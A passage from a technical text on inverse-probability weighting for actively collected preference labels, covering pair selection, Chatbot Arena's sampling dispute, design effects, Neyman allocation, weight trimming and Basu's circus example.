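The weights in the previous section treat a comparison as one item that the rule selects or skips. Some rules select individual responses instead, and the two selected responses form the comparison. Double Thompson sampling, which redraws reward models until it has two different top responses, works this way. The correct weight for such a comparison is one over the joint inclusion probability, the chance that the rule selects both responses. This probability equals the product of the two separate inclusion probabilities only if the selections are independent.

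### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has responses A, B and C, which rank highest in 50%, 30% and 20% of the plausible reward models. The rule can select the pair A and B in either order. It draws A and then B with probability $0.5\times\frac{0.3}{0.5}=0.30$, because B holds 0.3 of the 0.5 that remains once A is removed. It draws B and then A with probability $0.3\times\frac{0.5}{0.7}=0.21$. The pair's joint probability is therefore 0.51. Summing the joint probabilities of the pairs that contain each response shows that the rule selects A 84% of the time, B 68% and C 49%.

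| Pair | Joint probability | Product of separate probabilities | Joint divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| A and C | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Weighting by the product gives each pair, on average, only a fraction of the influence it should have, as shown in the last column. Dividing by the sum of the weights would correct the overall level, but the pair B and C would still count for little more than half as much as the pair A and B.

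The products are too large because the rule keeps exactly two responses, so keeping one makes the others less likely to be kept. If each response were kept independently with the same probability as before, the products would be correct, but the number of comparisons would vary. All three responses would be kept for 28% of prompts, and 25% of prompts would have no pair to compare.

Every pair must also have a positive probability of being selected together. Giving each response a positive selection probability doesn't guarantee this. For example, a rule that always keeps A and adds B or C at random selects every response at least half the time but never pairs B with C.

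### Selecting pairs or selecting their members

Statisticians call an average over all pairs of items in a set a U-statistic. Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026), in *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization*, compare two ways of estimating such an average from a sample. They prove that, with independent selections and the same expected number of pairs, the best scheme for sampling pairs directly has a variance no higher than that of any scheme that samples items and then pairs them up. Pairs built from sampled items share members, so one unlucky selection affects many pairs. Sampling items also doesn't allow a separate probability for each pair, such as a high one for A with B and a low one for A with C.

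The best probability of sampling a pair is proportional to its root-mean-square loss, as predicted from information that takes little computation to obtain. On a synthetic task where 0.9% of the pairs carried 93% of the total loss, sampling by such a proxy cut the variance up to 121-fold compared with uniform pair sampling. That task is extreme, and the gain depends on how well the proxy tracks the loss. Davy and colleagues aim to save computation rather than labels, but preference labels also cost money per pair, so their result supports letting the acquisition rule choose among whole comparisons.

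The argument changes when the expensive part is producing the responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several long solutions to a problem and an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, start from the fact that a common form of the training gradient is an average over pairs of solutions, with terms

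$$h_{ij}=\tfrac12(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j).$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s_i$ is the gradient of the log probability of solution $i$. Two right answers contribute nothing, and neither do two wrong ones. A solution is therefore useful only in combination with others, but the developer pays for each solution separately. PAIR, which stands for pairwise-aware inclusion reweighting, works as follows:

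1. Generate a short opening for every candidate solution.
2. Predict from each opening how likely the solution is to be right and how many more tokens it will take.
3. Give each candidate a probability $\pi_i$ of being finished, never below a fixed floor, and record it.
4. Flip a separate coin for each candidate and finish those that come up heads.
5. Weight every pair of finished solutions by $1/(\pi_i\pi_j)$.

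The product in step 5 is correct because the coins are independent. Without the weights, the expected error in the gradient is the average of $(\pi_i\pi_j-1)h_{ij}$ over all pairs, so pairs that the rule is more likely to select count too much relative to the rest. In a check on a fixed set of solutions, unweighted selection gave a biased gradient, and adding the weights removed the bias.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, PAIR reached an average accuracy of 49.2% on mathematics and coding problems, compared with 48.0% for the best method that scores prompts or solutions one at a time and 45.0% for finishing every solution. PAIR used 51% fewer tokens than finishing every solution. With a 4-billion-parameter model, its lead over the best one-at-a-time method was 1.4 points. PAIR changes both the choice of solutions and their weighting, so these comparisons don't show how much the weights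 contributed. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't cover clipping or reward standardisation, which developers normally use in this kind of training.

When two items are selected separately, the weight of the pair is the product of their individual weights, so it can grow quickly. Two responses that each had a 10% chance of selection give a pair with a weight of 100. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in choosing which items to label for a U-statistic. It divides by the sum of the pair weights, as the Hájek estimator does for single items, and mixes 70% active selection with 30% uniform selection when setting each item's probability. The mixing limits an item's weight to about 3.3 times its weight under uniform selection, and a pair's weight to about 11 times.

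Wang and colleagues also show that the best items to label are those where a wrong prediction would most shift the item's average contribution across all its pairs, not simply those whose labels are hardest to predict. Suppose the target is the average gap between the quality ratings of two random responses. If the prediction for a middling response is one point too high, its gap to the better half shrinks and its gap to the worse half grows, so the errors nearly cancel. For the best response, the same mistake adds a full point to every gap. The best rule therefore selects extreme responses for labeling more often than their uncertainty alone would suggest. On real datasets, Wang and colleagues report substantially more precise estimates than existing methods, with confidence intervals that kept their intended coverage.

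### Chatbot Arena's 2024 method

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a widely followed ranking. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a method that applies inverse-probability weights to these votes. This is a rare published use of design weights with human preference data.

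The method selects pairs of models directly, so nobody has to work out a joint probability. The same pair can also come up any number of times. This avoids the complications that arise when each labelled item leaves the pool, and the probability of the current draw is all that a weight requires. For a pair $a$ with $n_a$ votes so far, the probability of showing it in round $t$ is

$$P_t(a)\propto\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{aa}}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{aa}}{n_a+1}},$$

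where $\hat\Sigma_{aa}$ is the estimated variance for that pair. The difference measures how much one more vote would shrink the confidence interval for the pair's win rate. Between two pairs with equal variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400.

Chiang and colleagues then estimate the win matrix, which holds the win rate for every pair of models. With $A_t$ for the pair shown in round $t$ and $H_t$ for the vote (1 if the second model wins), the estimate after $T$ rounds is

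$$\hat\theta(a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{H_t\,\mathbf 1\{A_t=a\}}{P_t(a)}.$$

This is the Horvitz-Thompson idea applied to one round at a time. If a pair has a 2% chance of appearing in each of 1,000 rounds and the second model wins 12 times, the estimate is $12/0.02/1000=0.60$. For a single pair, the plain share of votes won would also approach the right answer. The weights become important when one score per model has to fit all the pairs at once. For this, the method fits the Bradley-Terry model to a weighted loss,

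$$\hat\xi=\arg\min_\xi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{P(A_t)}\,\ell_t(\xi),$$

where $\xi$ holds the models' scores and $\ell_t$ is the usual loss on vote $t$. The weights make the scores those that fit best when every pair of models is equally common.

Suppose model A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 75% of the time. No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all three rates. If all pairs are equally common, B ranks first, 0.07 above A, because its large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. If 80% of the votes compare A with B and the other two pairs get 10% each, an unweighted fit puts A first by 0.15. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's share (1.25, 10 and 10) puts B first again. The ranking therefore depends on the target distribution of pairs, and equal frequency is only one option. Under that target, a win over a weak model counts as much as a win over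 a close rival, and the scores depend on which other models are included.

Real votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from the site and found that votes between versions of the same model were more lopsided than the scores imply, with log odds 1.37 times as large. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Correcting for this hardly changed the ranking. Bakshi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reward models may have a similar problem, because their training data mix near-identical responses from one model with very different responses from several.

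The weighted fit also needs its own standard errors. The ordinary formula assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that every vote counts once. Chiang and colleagues use "sandwich" standard errors, which come from the covariance matrix

$$V=J^{-1}KJ^{-1}.$$

$J$ is the curvature of the weighted loss at the fitted scores, and $K$ is the sum of the squared gradients of the individual weighted votes. In the earlier sample of 50 everyday and 50 contested comparisons, weights of 18 and 2 led to a fitted weight for directness of 1.10. Software that treats the weighted comparisons as 1,000 separate votes reports a standard error of 0.07, but the sandwich formula gives 0.28. The sandwich error covers only the noise around the best-fitting scores, not the error from fitting one score per model to preferences that no such scores can match.

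Chiang and colleagues tested how many fewer votes the adaptive rule needs by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and simulating new votes from them. To estimate the win matrix to a precision of 0.2, random sampling needed 6,800 votes and the adaptive rule needed 4,400, or 35% fewer. To estimate the scores to a precision of 0.3, random sampling needed 17,200 and the adaptive rule needed 16,400, only 5% fewer. The rule is designed to estimate individual win rates, while a model's score draws on all of its battles and so depends less on which pairs get the votes. Since the simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the experiment doesn't test cases where the weights change the scores.

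### The dispute over unequal sampling

A year later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) argued that the site was not following its published sampling rule. They combined data on two million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, and they disclosed this. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for a model from the small company Reka was 3.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It let companies test unreleased versions privately and publish only the best, and Meta tested 27 such versions before releasing Llama 4. Among other changes,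 Singh and colleagues asked the site to return to the 2024 sampling rule.

Arena, as the platform is now called, replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It said that any provider may test several versions, and estimated the resulting advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, putting it at 40.9%. Much of that disagreement is about categories, since Singh and colleagues count 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together.

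Reweighting could correct the bias caused by unequal sampling. If the platform records the probability of showing each pair, the weighted fit recovers the scores it would give if all pairs were equally common, whichever models the platform shows most often. Reweighting can't make up for the lost precision, so a model that appears in a tenth as many battles still has a standard error roughly three times as large.

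Pairs of models that were never compared are a harder problem. Bakshi and colleagues' main dataset covers 129 models, which could form 8,256 pairs, but only 2,650 had at least 50 decisive votes. Weighting every pair equally would therefore put great weight on a handful of votes for some pairs, and it is impossible for pairs with no votes.

Retired models have no chance of appearing in new battles, so their scores rest on old prompts. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. In their simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed was enough to reorder the ranking. Weighting pairs of models doesn't restore the missing battles on newer prompts.

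Private testing lets a company choose which scores to publish based on the votes themselves. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. No weight based on how often the pairs appeared removes this advantage, though fresh votes after release do. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

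Under the platform's current policy, which differs from the 2024 rule, a public model's chance of being sampled is "typically uniform", with adjustments (Arena, 2026). Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only, so up to 80% may involve an unreleased one. The policy gives probabilities for individual models, but design weights for these battles would again require the joint probability of the two models shown. LMArena's open-source ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes a reweighting feature.

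### Choosing a pair for each prompt

A single ranking doesn't capture that one model may be better at code and another at poetry. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, aim to send each prompt to the model people would prefer for it. For every prompt, their method estimates the win rate $p$ of each pair of models and shows a pair with probability proportional to $p(1-p)$. If three pairs have win rates of 50%, 80% and 90%, their chances of being shown are 50%, 32% and 18%. The inverse weights are 2, 3.1 and 5.6, which are less extreme than those from a rule that mixes top-scoring pairs with uniform draws. The method also keeps estimated win rates away from 0 and 1, so every pair has some chance of selection.

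Roy and colleagues define the target as the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the true win rates under pair weights fixed in advance, usually equal ones, so the target doesn't depend on which pairs voters saw. They first fit scores to the predicted win rates for all pairs, then correct them using the observed votes, dividing each vote's prediction error by the pair's chance of appearing. If the prediction for a pair was 0.70, its first model won and the pair had a 10% chance of appearing, the vote enters the correction as $(1-0.70)/0.10=3.0$. They prove that the expected loss from choosing the wrong model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ votes, and that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

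In simulations of 1,000 votes, Roy and colleagues' sampling rule usually chose better models than uniform sampling did. Three other rules, maximum entropy, a rule that seeks the most informative pair and double Thompson sampling, did consistently worse than theirs, and sometimes worse than uniform sampling, when prompts came in a few distinct types and the final scores came from a Bradley-Terry fit. Misspecification doesn't explain these failures, because the simulated preferences followed Bradley-Terry scores. Roy and colleagues attribute them to the rules' original purpose, since several were designed to do well during data collection rather than to find the best model for each prompt at the end. In the setting with severe misspecification, most methods performed similarly.

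Results on real comparisons were mixed. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, the learned choices agreed with nearly 80% of the recorded preferences after 100 votes, while uniform sampling did only slightly better than chance. The gain was also large on an older Chatbot Arena dataset. On a newer one restricted to five strong models, Roy and colleagues found no advantage after 300 votes, and neither method did much better than chance. When all win rates are close to 50%, $p(1-p)$ is nearly the same for every pair, so the rule samples almost uniformly and the inverse weights are almost equal.

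## What weighting costs in variance

Weighting corrects the mix of a labelled set by counting some labels more heavily than others. The estimate then depends mostly on the few heavily weighted labels, so it varies more from one sample to the next. In the most lopsided set in the everyday/contested example, 800 of the 1,000 labels come from contested prompts, which make up only 10% of the pool. Each everyday comparison gets a weight of $0.9/0.2=4.5$ and each contested one a weight of $0.1/0.8=0.125$. One everyday label therefore counts as much as 36 contested ones, and the 200 everyday labels carry 90% of the total weight.

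### Effective sample size

In 1965 the survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a formula for this loss that needs only the weights $w_i$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The result is the effective sample size, meaning the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. Here it is

$$\frac{1000^2}{200\times4.5^2+800\times0.125^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{4062.5}\approx246.$$

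By this measure, the developer's 1,000 labels give the same precision as 246 labels from a simple random sample. The design effect expresses this loss as the variance of the estimate under the actual selection and weighting, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Kish's approximation to it is $1000/246=4.06$, so standard errors are about twice as large as under simple random sampling. A half-and-half sample, with weights of 1.8 and 0.2, loses much less precision. Its effective size is about 610 and its Kish design effect is 1.64.

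The formula doesn't use the answers, so a developer can apply it before buying any labels. But it gives the same figure for every quantity the developer might estimate, and the true design effect differs between them. For the win rate on contested prompts alone, the lopsided sample has 800 relevant labels where a random sample would have about 100, so the variance is about an eighth as large.

### Why the actual variance ratio is 3.5

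The true ratio for the pool's win rate takes two lines to calculate. A yes-or-no answer with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 for everyday prompts and 0.21 for contested ones. With 200 and 800 labels, the variance of the weighted win rate is

$$\frac{0.9^2\times0.16}{200}+\frac{0.1^2\times0.21}{800}=0.00065.$$

A simple random sample of 1,000 has a variance of $0.75\times0.25/1000=0.00019$. The ratio is 3.47, noticeably less than Kish's 4.06.

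According to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, Kish derived the formula for weights that vary "for reasons other than statistical efficiency". The formula treats the answers as equally variable and unrelated to the weights, but in this example everyday prompts have both the large weights and the high win rate. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, derived a correction for this case. Its first term multiplies Kish's figure by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between an item's answer and its selection probability. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.12, because the difference between the two kinds of prompt accounts for 12% of the variance in the answers. That part of the variance affects a random sample, which may happen to contain too many contested prompts, but not a sample with fixed numbers of each kind. Removing that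 part brings 4.06 down to 3.58. The rest of the gap arises because everyday answers, which have nearly all the weight, vary slightly less than contested ones.

When the number of everyday labels varies randomly around 200, Spencer's second term raises the design effect of the plain Horvitz-Thompson estimator to about 14. The Hájek estimator brings it back to 3.5.

In this example, weighting is worthwhile even with a design effect of 3.5. Without weights, the estimated win rate is 40% instead of 75%, and that 35-point error far outweighs any gain in precision. The weighted estimate has the lower mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) with as few as five labels, one everyday and four contested. Weighting can make the estimate worse if the groups hardly differ. If people preferred the direct answer on 75% of contested prompts and 80% of everyday ones, the unweighted estimate would be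 off by only 3.5 points and would have the lower mean squared error up to about 380 labels.

### When weighting lowers the variance

Weighting can sometimes reduce variance. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, studied surveys in which some people don't reply and those who do are reweighted within groups. If reply rates differ between groups but answers don't, weighting adds variance without removing bias, and Kish's formula is about right. If answers differ between groups, weighting can reduce variance as well as bias. For example, a random sample of 1,000 comparisons might contain 85 contested prompts instead of the expected 100. Weighting contested and uncontested prompts back to their known shares corrects this chance imbalance, and over many samples it reduces the variance of the win rate by 12%. Kish's formula can't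 show this reduction because its design effect is never below 1.

Selection probabilities can also be chosen so that the weights steady the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues prove an extreme version in their Theorem 7. If the rule draws each item with probability proportional to its loss, both of their corrected estimators equal the average loss over the pool exactly, whatever the number of labels. The four comparisons A to D from the earlier example, with losses of 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, show why. The losses add up to 2.4, so A's probability is 0.5 and C's is 0.125. Dividing each loss by four times its probability gives

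$$\frac{1.2}{4\times0.5}=0.60,\qquad\frac{0.3}{4\times0.125}=0.60.$$

Every possible draw gives the true average of 0.60, because a large loss always comes with a proportionally small weight. A less perfect rule still helps if it tends to give hard items a higher chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a fixed model on handwritten digits, which they selected with a randomised version of BALD. The corrected estimates of the model's loss varied about as much as the uncorrected ones, or less. On a toy regression problem with a poorly matched selection rule, the correction removed the bias but left a high variance.

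Developers cannot use the exact rule, because a comparison's loss depends on a label they have not yet bought. The best available substitute is the root-mean-square loss that Davy and colleagues use for sampling pairs, here averaged over the two possible labels. For a reward model with accurate probabilities, this is 0.69 for an even match and 0.73 for a comparison with a 90% favourite. When the favourite wins, the loss is close to zero, but in an occasional upset it is 2.3, and squaring increases the effect of upsets on the average. The two comparisons should therefore have nearly the same chance of selection, although the entropy rule would always select the even match first.

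*Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (Pydi and Lokhande, 2019) treats the missing label more cautiously. It assumes that the current model's prediction is wrong, calculates the resulting loss, and draws items in proportion to the square root of that loss. This minimises an upper bound on the error. Applied to Bradley-Terry predictions, it would make the 90% favourite 1.8 times as likely to be drawn as the even match. Confident predictions get more labels because they would produce the largest losses if wrong, which is almost the reverse of uncertainty sampling.

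### Neyman allocation

A developer who can sort the pool into groups has a simpler question to answer: how many labels should each group get? Let group $h$ make up a share $W_h$ of the pool, let $S_h$ be the standard deviation of its answers, and let $n_h$ be its number of labels. For a pool much larger than the sample, the variance of the weighted average is

$$V=\sum_h\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}.$$

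One more label in group $h$ lowers $V$ by about $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. If this figure were larger for one group than for another, moving a label to the first group would reduce the variance. At the best allocation it is therefore the same for all groups, which means

$$n_h\propto W_hS_h,\qquad V_{\min}=\frac{\left(\sum_hW_hS_h\right)^2}{n}.$$

Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule allocates labels in proportion to each group's share of prompts multiplied by its standard deviation. Everyday prompts have a 90% share and a standard deviation of 0.40, and contested prompts have a 10% share and a standard deviation of 0.46, so the products are 0.360 and 0.046. Contested prompts should therefore get 11% of the labels, or 113 out of 1,000. In the lopsided sample they get 800, and adding one everyday label would reduce the variance of the estimate about a thousand times as much as adding one contested label.

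The most informative comparisons for the learner are therefore not the most efficient ones for estimating the population average. The entropy rule would label contested comparisons first, but for estimating the average they justify only 113 labels instead of 100, because their answers are only slightly noisier than everyday ones. The same allocation is optimal for the one-weight reward model, since its weight depends only on the estimated win rate. The standard error of that weight is 0.07 with 113 contested labels and 0.14 with the lopsided sample.

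Neyman's rule also works without groups. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes a version for single items, which selects each item with probability proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance. For a win rate, that square root is roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so an even match is 1.7 times as likely to be selected as one with a 90% favourite. This rule favours close matches much less strongly than ranking by $p(1-p)$ does.

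However, the developer must know the variances before collecting the labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) estimates them from an automatic judge, using $s(1-s)$ for an item with score $s$. On preference data from HelpSteer3, this reduced the mean squared error by 3% with a Mistral judge and 7% with a Qwen judge. But when the judge's scores are close to 1, the estimated variance is close to zero, which cut one group's quota from 25 labels to five. If the judge is overconfident, this moves labels away from a group that needs them.

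Estimating the variances from a small pilot sample can fail too. Five pilot labels on everyday prompts have a 33% chance of all agreeing. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns that group no more labels. According to *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026), earlier work found that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than giving every group the same number of labels. *TS-Neyman* (2026) therefore keeps updating the allocation as labels arrive, sampling plausible variances instead of using a single estimate.

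The refinement is worthwhile only if the standard deviations differ enough. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) weighs the gain from learning them against the drawbacks of an adaptive design. In this example, labelling in proportion to the pool (900 everyday and 100 contested prompts) already gives a design effect of 0.88, and Neyman allocation reduces the variance by only another 0.2%.

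Neyman allocation minimises the variance of one average, which may not be what the decision requires. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) studies labels collected to decide whether to adopt a new version of a model. It proves that Neyman allocation can assign too few labels to prompts where a bad outcome would be serious but an AI judge is confident that none will occur. Evidence in favour of the update then builds up very slowly, even if the judge's probabilities are correct.

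### Optimal sampling for logistic models

A reward model usually has many parameters, and the developer cares more about its predictions than about any one win rate. When the score is linear in the features, the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, so results on optimal sampling for logistic regression apply.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning*, look for the draw probabilities that minimise the expected loss of a model trained with inverse weights. If the model is well specified, the answer for a comparison with feature difference $x$ is

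$$q(x)\propto\sqrt{p(1-p)\;x^\top M^{-1}x},$$

where $M$ is the average Fisher information over the pool. The factor $x^\top M^{-1}x$ is large for comparisons unlike most of the others. For large networks, Lin and colleagues avoid inverting $M$ by measuring how much the scores vary across independently trained models.

BALD and D-optimal design score single comparisons by the expression under the root, up to a constant. They take the highest-scoring comparisons, whereas the optimal rule draws at random in proportion to the square root of the score. For the four made-up comparisons in the BALD table, drawing in proportion to the score itself would give the least informative comparison about 20 times the weight it has under uniform selection, compared with 3.6 times when drawing in proportion to the square root.

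For a reward model with separate weights for everyday and contested prompts, the expected excess loss over the pool is proportional to $\sum_hW_h/n_h$, which is smallest when $n_h\propto\sqrt{W_h}$. Here $W_h$ is 0.9 for everyday prompts and 0.1 for contested ones. Their square roots are in a ratio of three to one, so contested prompts should get 25% of the labels. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) instead minimises the sum of the variances of the model's weights (A-optimality), which would give contested prompts 47% here. D-optimal design would give them exactly half.

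The table compares these allocations for 1,000 labels. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| Allocation | Contested labels | Kish effective size | Actual design effect, pool win rate | Standard error, pool win rate | Standard error, contested win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Neyman | 113 | 998 | 0.88 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Lowest expected loss, two weights | 250 | 893 | 0.97 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
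| D-optimal, two weights | 500 | 610 | 1.40 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Mostly contested | 800 | 246 | 3.47 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The third row is a good compromise. It has two and a half times as many contested labels as a random sample, and its estimate for the pool is slightly more precise than the random sample's. Kish's formula would have predicted a loss of precision equivalent to discarding 11% of the labels. Increasing the contested labels from 500 to 800 adds little precision even for contested prompts, and it more than doubles the variance for the pool.

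*Optimal Subsampling* addresses a different problem, in which all the labels exist and computation is the limiting factor. Its method can therefore use the labels to set the sampling probabilities. It first fits a rough model to a pilot sample, then uses that model to approximate the optimal probabilities. A follow-up, *More Efficient Estimation for Logistic Regression with Optimal Subsample* (2018), gets more precise estimates from the same subsamples.

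The derivation by Lin and colleagues assumes a well-specified model, and without one their optimal rule can do worse than uniform selection. They trained an image classifier on 600 pictures chosen from a labelled set of planes and cars. It reached 88% accuracy with uniform selection but only 75% with the optimal rule. They suspected that the rule had picked too many unusual pictures, in regions where a small misspecification does great damage. In a simulation with 1,000 rare items among 201,000, they corrupted the labels of the rare items only. The optimal rule did well without corruption but worse than uniform selection when the corruption was strong. They improved the results considerably by capping the uncertainty score before setting the selection probabilities. That cap changes which items are selected, so a developer who already has the labels can cap only the weights.

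### Capping the largest weights

Survey statisticians call capping large weights "trimming". In the lopsided sample, suppose the developer caps the everyday weight of 4.5 at 2 and divides by the new sum of the weights. Everyday labels now have a total weight of $200\times2=400$ and contested ones $800\times0.125=100$, so the estimate treats the pool as 80% everyday and 20% contested. The estimated win rate falls from 75% to $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.3=0.70$, and the effective sample size rises from 246 to about 308.

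With 1,000 labels, trimming lowers the variance from 0.00065 to 0.00052 but adds a squared bias of $0.05^2=0.0025$, which makes the mean squared error more than four times as large. Adding labels reduces the variance but not the bias. With $n$ labels in the same proportions, trimming reduces the variance by $0.128/n$, which exceeds the squared bias only if $n$ is below about 51. A developer with 40 labels would therefore gain slightly from trimming, but should stop using it as the dataset grows.

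*Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (Zong, Zhu and Zou, 2018) makes a stronger case for trimming. The method raises the smallest inclusion probabilities to a threshold, which caps the weights. In one simulation, a third of 3,000 items had an inclusion probability of 0.001, and the others had 0.08 or 0.2. Raising the smallest to 0.08 cut the mean squared error by 37%. Almost all of the remaining error was bias, though, with the trimmed estimate about a third too low on average. That may be acceptable for a single estimate from a small sample, but training a reward model on such weights would build that bias into its scores.

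Their theoretical guarantee is for a more cautious threshold. To set it, they sort the inclusion probabilities from smallest to largest, find the largest $K$ for which the $K$th probability is at most $1/(K+1)$, and raise all smaller probabilities to the $K$th. If selections are independent, the trimmed estimator never has a larger mean squared error than the original. This protects against a handful of extreme weights, but it would leave the everyday/contested sample unchanged because all the everyday prompts share the same smallest probability.

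A developer can check a proposed cap by comparing the estimates with and without it. Little and Vartivarian do this for weighted and unweighted means. They square the difference between the two, subtract the part expected from sampling noise, and treat the remainder as squared bias. In their simulations, choosing the mean with the lower estimated error did somewhat better than always weighting. A developer could use the same check to see that a cap of 2 is too low here, if there are enough everyday labels to measure a five-point shift.

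### Drawing part of the sample uniformly

The developer can avoid extreme weights when selecting data instead of repairing them afterwards. Suppose a uniform draw chooses half of the 1,000 labels and the acquisition rule chooses the other half, still taking 80% of its half from contested prompts. The combined sample has 450 contested labels with a weight of 0.22 and 550 everyday labels with a weight of 1.64. The Kish design effect falls from 4.06 to about 1.5, and the actual design effect falls from 3.5 to about 1.3.

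When half the items are drawn uniformly, every item has at least half the chance of selection that it would have under fully uniform sampling, whatever the acquisition rule, so no weight can exceed 2. More generally, if the uniform share is $\lambda$, neither the weights nor the Kish design effect can exceed $1/\lambda$. Even if the rule's half contained only contested prompts, the weight on everyday prompts would be exactly 2 and the Kish design effect would be 1.8. The same minimum chance of selection satisfies the condition under which Farquhar and colleagues prove that their estimators converge to the true loss.

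Mixing in uniform draws leaves fewer labels for the comparisons that the selection rule would choose. This raises the standard error of the contested win rate from 1.6 to 2.2 points, which is still less than half of its value under random sampling. Unlike trimming, mixing limits the weights without adding bias, but the developer has to decide on it before collecting the labels.

The weights must come from the combined probability, because an everyday label carries the same information whichever half it came from. Giving the uniformly drawn labels a weight of 1 and the others their original weights of 4.5 and 0.125 is also unbiased, but the few everyday labels in the rule's half then keep their large weights, and the actual design effect is about 2.2 instead of 1.3.

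### Basu's elephant

The best-known objection to inverse weighting is a story in Basu (1971), *The Circus Example*. A circus owner needs the total weight of 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. Three years earlier, an elephant called Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician protests that this can't be unbiased, and they compromise by choosing the elephant at random, with probability 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the other 49.

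The draw picks Sambo, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is Sambo's weight times 100/99, little more than the weight of one elephant. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the largest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimator is still unbiased because the rare, enormous overestimates balance the usual underestimate on average over all possible draws, but the owner has only one draw.

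An acquisition rule that selects the top-scoring pairs, mixed with 1% uniform draws, comes close to this design because the uniform draws produce labels with weights near 100.

One reply is that the statistician chose terrible probabilities. Inverse weighting is precise when the probabilities are roughly proportional to the quantity measured, as in Theorem 7, but Sambo doesn't weigh thousands of times as much as the others. If the probabilities had been proportional to the elephants' old weights, drawing any elephant would have given a sensible estimate. This reply defends the estimator, but it also implies that knowing the probabilities isn't enough to get a good estimate.

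Datta and Polson (2026) recount in *Inverse Probability Weighting* that Jaroslav Hájek replied by proposing an estimator that uses the old records directly. He multiplied the herd's old total by the ratio of the weighted new measurements to the weighted old ones. With one elephant, the selection probability appears in both parts of the ratio and cancels. If Sambo is selected, the estimate is 50 times his weight, which was the owner's original answer. If Jumbo is selected, it is the old total scaled by Jumbo's own growth. The estimator is slightly biased in general, but it cannot produce the circus's absurd answers. It also relies on having a reasonable prediction for every elephant, and the use of predicted labels for reward models is based on the same idea.

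Basu wanted a more radical conclusion, that selection probabilities should play no part in the estimate once the data have been collected. Di Zio (2023) credits Basu's paper with showing that inference based on those probabilities can't be reconciled with the likelihood principle, which MacKay later used to dismiss the bias of active learning.

A counterexample by James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov, simplified by Larry Wasserman, challenges that conclusion. In their example, there are far more groups than observations, each group has its own unknown success rate, and the chance of observing an outcome varies between groups in a known way. Most groups contribute no data, so the likelihood contains almost no information about their rates. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator still works because it needs only the known probabilities.

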